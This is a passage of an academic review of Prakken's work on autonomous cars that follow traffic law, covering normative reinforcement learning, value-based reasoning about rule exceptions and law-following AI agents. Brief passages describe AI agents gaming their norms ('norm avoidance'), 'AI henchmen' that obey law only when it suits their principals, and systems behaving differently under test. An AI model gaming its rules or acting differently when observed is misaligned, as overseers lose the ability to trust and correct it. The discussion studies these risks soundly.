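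Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extended the approach to neural networks and the game Pac-Man. They dropped the strict ranking, partly because it would keep a car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions from ever leaving the garage, since every trip carries some risk that no amount of usefulness could outweigh. Instead, they searched for penalties that gave a good overall balance.

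With a simple ban on eating ghosts, violations fell from about 3.7 per game to less than 0.01. The results were more mixed when the ban conflicted with a higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost early in the game. One learning algorithm broke that duty in about 4% of games, while another, with the same formal norms and penalties, broke it in about 40%. Developers can discover such a difference only by testing, as Prakken expected of the training approach.

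### Safe driving and missed directions

Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that Prakken discussed, has since tested its cars extensively on public roads. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). California still barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles considered the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

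Prakken had warned of this kind of problem in 2017. Google's cars relied on maps of signs and traffic lights, and he pointed out that maps do not show temporary changes such as an official's directions. According to a 2014 magazine article he quoted, the car detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels and would not notice a police officer waving for traffic to stop. Google responded to a similar worry, about stop signs missing from the map, by saying that the car would remain safe because it always watched for traffic and pedestrians. Prakken answered that a car might well avoid hitting the officer but still disobey the signal to stop.

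The 2026 case is a little different, because a car that tries to get around patrol cars has presumably detected them. It seems not to have recognised that the way they were driving was an order. A formal rule that officials' directions override everything else is easy to write, and Dutch law already has one, but it would not have helped unless the car had also recognised the manoeuvre as a direction.

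The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Injury crashes measure how well a car achieves one purpose of traffic law, but not whether it obeys officers or stays out of closed lanes. A good average over 270 million miles also tells us little about rare situations. This is a general weakness of empirical testing as a check on legal compliance.

A car may enter a closure because of a learned component, an outdated map or a badly written rule, and each needs a different remedy. The error alone therefore does not show that training was the wrong approach. Google's description suggests a largely learned driving system, but it dates from 2016.

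### When a log file is enough

Finding the cause is harder if nobody can explain how the system works. Prakken thought the opacity of machine learning was less of a problem for cars than for legal tools, because a log file might be enough in court.

A court can often decide liability without knowing why a self-driving car acted as it did. Under Dutch traffic law, liability depends mostly on whether the driver broke a rule and, in some cases, whether harm followed. A record of speeds, positions and signals can establish both. A regulator deciding whether to let the cars back on the freeway has a harder task, because it must judge whether they will do the same thing again. It is unlikely to be able to tell from a log of the numbers inside a neural network.

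A log from a design like RoTRA would be more useful because it would contain the car's beliefs and the advice it received, so investigators could tell whether the car had a false belief or ignored a rule. They would still have to trust the log. Collenette and colleagues assume that the car reports its state truthfully, but they mention that regulators cannot always assume this, citing Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test.

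In his 2024 inaugural address, Prakken demands much more transparency, but from programs that argue about the law. He discusses a program that predicted from the text of judgments, with 79% accuracy, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Later research on such predictions found that "district prosecution office" was among the phrases that best predicted a violation. The presence of that phrase is no reason for deciding a case, and a judge has to give reasons. A car that slows down near a school because of an equally meaningless correlation still complies, at least for as long as the correlation lasts.

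He therefore proposes a hybrid for legal argument, in which a knowledge-based core does the reasoning and a language model translates the user's account into formal input and the result back into ordinary language. Language models could also help people extract rules from legal texts when building the system. He allows that purely generative systems may eventually become reliable enough.

Prakken's evidence that generative models were not yet reliable is now out of date. In the studies he cites, GPT-3.5 made up legal information in 69% of its answers and GPT-4 in 43%, although GPT-4 also passed a simulated American bar exam. One of his objections, however, does not depend on the model. In *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), he argues that evaluators can inspect the knowledge, reasoning and output of a knowledge-based program, but often only the output of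 a generative one. He accepted the same limitation for trained cars, but evaluators can count a car's crashes and the red lights it runs, whereas they have no agreed measure of how good an argument is.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) avoided that difficulty by using puzzles with a single correct answer. The model should believe witnesses unless someone testifies that they are lying. Suppose Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and Charlie says that Bob is lying. Charlie's testimony defeats Bob's, so the model should believe Alice again, much as the duty to keep right applied again when an officer's order defeated the traffic-jam exception.

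On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model designed for reasoning, solved all 75 chains it received. Steging and colleagues then gave it 262 puzzles in which several witnesses could contradict the first one, chosen from those that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. o1-preview made 22 mistakes, and in each it accepted the first witness's testimony when it should not have.

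These models date from 2024 and far more capable ones have replaced them, so their error rates don't show what language models can do now. If current models apply ranked rules reliably, Prakken's argument for formal specification is weaker at the step that was already in doubt. A language model could read the traffic regulations in ordinary language and judge the millions of test runs that lawyers cannot. Developers would then need a way to check its verdicts, and a formal version of the precise rules would be an obvious choice.

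## When a machine may break a rule, and how law relates to ethics

A program with a formal version of the traffic rules can work out what the law requires, but Prakken does not think that a car should always do it. Driving a few miles above the speed limit is illegal but socially acceptable when every other car in the queue is doing the same. So is passing a stationary vehicle where the law forbids changing lanes, as long as no traffic is approaching. Prakken therefore calls the behaviour of autonomous systems rule-guided rather than rule-governed. A rule-governed car would obey every applicable rule, whereas a rule-guided car also takes into account factors such as social conventions, goals and common sense, which can sometimes override the law. The designers still have to specify what the law requires, because otherwise the car cannot detect when it is departing from it.

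### Exceptions and violations

A car that does not do what a rule says has not necessarily broken the law. It helps to distinguish three situations:

- *A legal exception applies.* Suppose a driver safely goes through a red light to get a wounded person to hospital in time. Under Dutch law the duty to stop gives way, because a general principle allows people to violate a criminal provision when this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest.
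- *The act is illegal but socially accepted.* This is the speeding queue. The police could fine the driver, but few people would object to the driving.
- *The act is illegal but morally required, at least in the eyes of the person doing it.* Prakken gives no traffic example. Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, discuss a doctor who helped consenting patients to die in a country where this was a crime unless the sole purpose was to relieve pain. After several acquittals he gave a lethal injection himself and publicly confessed, hoping that a court would declare such acts lawful. The court convicted him of murder.

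The doctor's defence was that the exception for pain relief covered him, so people can disagree about which of these situations they are in.

In his 2016 position paper, Prakken wrote that the reasoning is logically the same whether an exception is legal or social. In both cases the program has to determine whether the behaviour falls under some general exception. That seems right, but engineers still have to keep legal and social exceptions separate. If they add "everyone else is speeding" to the formal rules as an exception to the speed limit, the program will conclude that speeding along with other traffic is lawful, which a court will reject. It would be better to leave the speed limit in force and let a separate part of the program decide when to depart from it.

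Social acceptance may also depend on who breaks the rule. A manufacturer that programs its cars to speed has decided in advance, and in writing, to break the law on behalf of all its customers, while a driver who goes along with the traffic makes a small decision on the spot. Prakken does not discuss whether people would also tolerate the manufacturer's decision.

### Why Prakken expects law and ethics to agree

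One might worry that a car designed to obey the law will ignore good ethical reasons for breaking it. Prakken thinks that this risk is "not very real". His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Traffic ethics has to come from the same values that traffic law promotes, namely safe and efficient traffic. For autonomous vehicles, the legal and ethical requirements therefore almost completely coincide.
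2. Applying the law already involves fairness, justice and common sense. Many ethical reasons for overriding a rule will fall under a general legal exception, as with the wounded passenger.
3. Where the statutes contain no suitable exception, courts can set a rule aside on the basis of unwritten principles, as in the case of the murderous heir.

The first premise is plausible, although it matters who bears the risk as well as how safe and efficient traffic is. Dutch liability law deliberately protects pedestrians and cyclists against motorists. Since the law includes that value too, omitting it from the premise does little to weaken the claim that law and ethics coincide on the road.

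The other two premises are true of the law as judges apply it, but a car has only the law as its designers have represented it. Prakken says that logic cannot identify an exception that nobody has entered. A car programmed with the red-light rule but not the principle of necessity will wait at the light even with a wounded passenger. Adding the principle would not help much, because the program would still have to determine whether running the light was necessary. A car may therefore be unable to act on ethical reasons even where the law allows for them.

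Prakken limits the claim to vehicles and says that for many other applications the differences between law and ethics may be considerable. The obvious case is an unjust law. Unwritten principles can correct a rule that fits badly with the rest of the law, but they are less likely to help when the injustice was the purpose of the rule. One of his examples from 2016 is an information system that decides who may see privacy-sensitive data. If a statute gave the secret police access to dissidents' medical records, a system that obeyed the law would hand them over.

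An act can also be lawful but wrong. Article 5 WVW makes this less common in traffic by forbidding any dangerous behaviour that the specific rules don't cover. A financial trading program, another of Prakken's examples, might comply with all the regulations and still take advantage of inexperienced investors.

### Anticipation before moral algorithms

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked people what a self-driving car should do in several simple dilemmas. In one, the car can either kill a pedestrian or drive into a wall and kill its passenger. They concluded that it is important to study which "moral algorithms" to program into cars. Prakken thinks researchers should first study "legal algorithms" for avoiding such situations by driving carefully without slowing traffic too much.

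His reasons come from Dutch liability law. Under Article 185 WVW, the owner of a motor vehicle can be liable to a pedestrian or cyclist even if the driver was not negligent and broke no traffic rule. The owner can plead force majeure, but this defence almost never succeeds. The rule is based on the idea that motor vehicles are inherently dangerous and that drivers deliberately accept the risk.

A rational owner wants to avoid paying damages, and so has a reason to want careful driving even where no specific traffic rule requires it. Courts expect extra care near obstacles, pedestrian crossings, cycle paths and bus stops, and they are strictest if the driver saw the victim or should have seen them.

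When two motor vehicles collide, ordinary tort law applies, but the courts compare the driver with a perfect driver, and only someone who meets that standard escapes liability completely. Even a small mistake in a car can have very serious consequences, so the law encourages people to drive as well as possible.

Most of these cases concern whether the driver should have slowed down earlier. Dilemmas like those of Bonnefon and colleagues rarely come up. In the closest case Prakken mentions, a driver swerved into the left lane at night because a roe deer had run onto the road, and hit another car. The Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious harm to himself.

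Prakken is probably right to put preventing dilemmas first, since a car that slows down near a bus stop will face fewer of them. But the lack of court cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because human drivers seldom have time to choose whom to hit, and so courts seldom have to judge such a choice. A car's designers do have time to choose, and their program will do something in these situations whether or not they have thought about it.

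Anticipation also involves value judgements. A car can avoid almost every accident by driving very slowly, but then it impedes traffic, as Google's car did at 24 mph. Deciding how much delay to accept for a little more safety is less dramatic than deciding whether to sacrifice a passenger, but it comes up on every trip.

### Arguing from the values behind a rule

In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) want machines to reason about such questions themselves. Modgil is Prakken's co-author on ASPIC+. An early version of the paper appeared at the same 2016 workshop as Prakken's position paper, but neither side cites the other's work on this problem.

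Bench-Capon and Modgil argue against simply making violations impossible. In their example, a park uses bollards to keep vehicles out, but when someone has a heart attack there, the ambulance cannot get in. The ban was meant to keep park users safe, and now it endangers one of them. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that a machine acting in the real world should consider the values that a norm serves, so that it can recognise when to violate the norm and find the best way to do so.

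In their method, the machine builds arguments for and against each action, based on the values that the action would promote or set back. An argument defeats another that it attacks only if its value ranks at least as high as the other's. Two machines with the same facts but different rankings can therefore reach different decisions.

They illustrate this with the British rule that drivers keep to the left. A stationary obstacle blocks the car's lane while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane, and both vehicles can stop safely. Each vehicle has five options (continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement), which gives 25 combinations. The relevant values are the progress and safety of each vehicle and the safety of pedestrians.

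| The car | The oncoming vehicle | Values set back |
|---|---|---|
| continues or slows down | does anything | the car's own progress and safety |
| stops | does anything | the car's own progress |
| changes lane | continues or slows down | progress and safety of both |
| changes lane | stops | the other vehicle's progress |
| changes lane | changes lane | the other vehicle's progress and safety |
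| changes lane | mounts the pavement | possibly pedestrians' safety |
| mounts the pavement | does anything | possibly pedestrians' safety |

If safety ranks above progress, the car obeys the rule and stops. If progress matters enough to risk a collision, the car changes lane and relies on the other driver to be less reckless and stop. When nothing is coming, changing lane harms none of these values, so it is better than waiting or mounting the pavement. The same reasoning determines whether the car should break the rule and how it should do so.

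In the Netherlands, driving around the obstacle would probably not break the law, because drivers only have to keep right as far as is reasonable. Bench-Capon and Modgil's method is more useful for Prakken's own example of a stationary vehicle where the law does forbid changing lanes. Prakken says that other factors may override the law there but gives no procedure for weighing them, and their method provides one.

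They also hope that it will help machines deal with unforeseen situations. Reasoning from values can handle new combinations of known features, but someone has to include those features first. In their traffic example, they chose the relevant features beforehand, such as whether there is an obstacle and whether the oncoming vehicle can stop, so the model cannot represent a child who steps out from behind the obstacle.

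The decision also depends on how the machine ranks its values. Bench-Capon and Modgil think morality may allow more than one ranking, but not every ranking. In the fable they use, a grasshopper sings for an ant in return for food. Under any acceptable ranking, the ant must give the grasshopper food if the ant asked for the singing and has food to spare.

Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest looking for an acceptable ranking of values in the society where the machine will act. Court decisions often reveal which values judges prefer, and an earlier program called AGATHA searched for the ranking that best explained a set of cases. Fables and parables are another source, because people wrote them to promote particular values. Bench-Capon and Modgil do not propose machine learning for this. It is good at finding rules that hold in many cases, whereas a single court decision can establish an important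 exception.

If the ranking comes from court decisions, the machine's reasons for breaking the law will come largely from the law itself. This brings their position closer to Prakken's, but it has the same weakness when laws are unjust, because the courts' ranking may be unjust too.

### Whose norms count

People may also disagree about who should choose the values. In an example from Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The program that advises the home takes its name from Pinocchio's conscience and contains norms from the family, the manufacturer and the law:

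- The parents' norms imply that the home should tell them and leave the police out of it.
- The manufacturer's norms imply that it should protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- The law's norms imply that it should alert the police.
- The teenager objects that smoking for medical purposes is not illegal, but the home has observed that the purpose is recreational, which defeats this argument.

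Two consistent positions remain. One consists of the law's argument and promotes legality and health. The other combines the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments and promotes responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to consumers and health. The example assumes that legality ranks highest and health lowest.

The program then has to compare two sets of values. Liao and colleagues take two principles for this from Modgil and Prakken's work on argumentation. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything else, so the law's position wins and the home alerts the police. Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the other set. Both sets contain health, the lowest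 value, so they tie.

Whether the home reports a child to the police therefore depends on a rather technical choice. With this ranking and the democratic principle, a position that promotes legality beats every position that does not, even though Liao and colleagues had said they did not want to put the law above the manufacturer's concerns in every case.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), the later version, uses a more gradual procedure. The program first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments, taken together, resolve the conflict. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms and constructs new arguments from them. If that also fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context. The stakeholders still have to predict the ethically sensitive situations, which Liao, Pardo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

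Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses advisers of this kind to supervise programs that learn by trial and error, and describes a further problem called norm avoidance, where a program may learn to game its norms, for instance by bringing about circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. Allowing a machine more exceptions gives it more opportunities to do this.

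### Choosing to comply and judging compliance

According to Ceci and Bianculli, research on legal reasoning has concentrated on judges, who evaluate an act after it has happened. Someone who still has to act faces an uncertain outcome, and their decision depends on goals, values and the risk of punishment as well as on the law. For example, if the fine for riding a bus without a ticket is €10 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is €1. A purely self-interested passenger will then buy a ticket only if it costs less than €1.

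People also tend to choose an action first and then look for an interpretation of the law that permits it. A program that learned only from the justifications people give in court would get a misleading picture of why they acted. Ceci and Bianculli therefore want automated agents to weigh values and legal restrictions in each situation, "as a human would". They present this as a concern for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

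This is useful for explaining behaviour, but it is a doubtful standard for machines, since humans also dodge fares. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that obey the law only when doing so serves the people they work for, and compares them to a drug smuggler who obeys the traffic rules to avoid attracting the police. A self-driving car that behaved this way might do well in every test and still break rules that nobody enforced.

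Prakken's use of the liability rules has a similar weakness. He derives careful driving from the wish to avoid paying damages, and that reason is only as strong as the threat of having to pay. But he does not rely on it alone, since the car also has to obey the traffic rules.

### AI agents that obey human law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They define these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. In one of their scenarios, criminals use an agent to extort $90,000 in cryptocurrency from a sixteen-year-old. In another, a president orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate a political opponent. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where legal immunity often makes it hard to hold anyone accountable afterwards.

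They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. They care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and they are open to letting an agent take some actions that may turn out to be illegal. This differs a little from rule-guided behaviour, because an agent that takes a legal risk is unsure what the law requires, whereas Prakken's car in the speeding queue knows that it is over the limit.

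The proposal also differs from Prakken's in its technical assumptions. O'Keefe and colleagues reject the older idea of translating a small number of laws into code, because current AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Their list of earlier work that took the older view includes Leenes and Lucivero's 2014 article, Prakken's main source, but not Prakken's own work. His position would fit only partly on that list, because he wanted a formal specification but held that it could not settle what open terms mean.

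Law-following AI has since become its own research topic. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) report on a meeting of more than forty scholars. Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) critically examines the idea that AI agents could have legal duties without being legal persons.

O'Keefe and colleagues treat their proposal as a form of AI alignment. They argue that in a democracy, aligning AI with laws that the public's representatives have passed is more legitimate than aligning it with values that someone else has chosen. Prakken's 2016 and 2017 papers do not use the term "value alignment". He noted in 2017 that researchers mostly studied the problem as part of machine ethics, and argued that making machines obey the law belongs to the field of AI and law.

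The argument from legitimacy is weaker outside democracies. A law-following agent would refuse a president's order to assassinate an opponent because it is illegal. If a dictator had first changed the law to permit such killings, the agent would need a reason other than the law to refuse.
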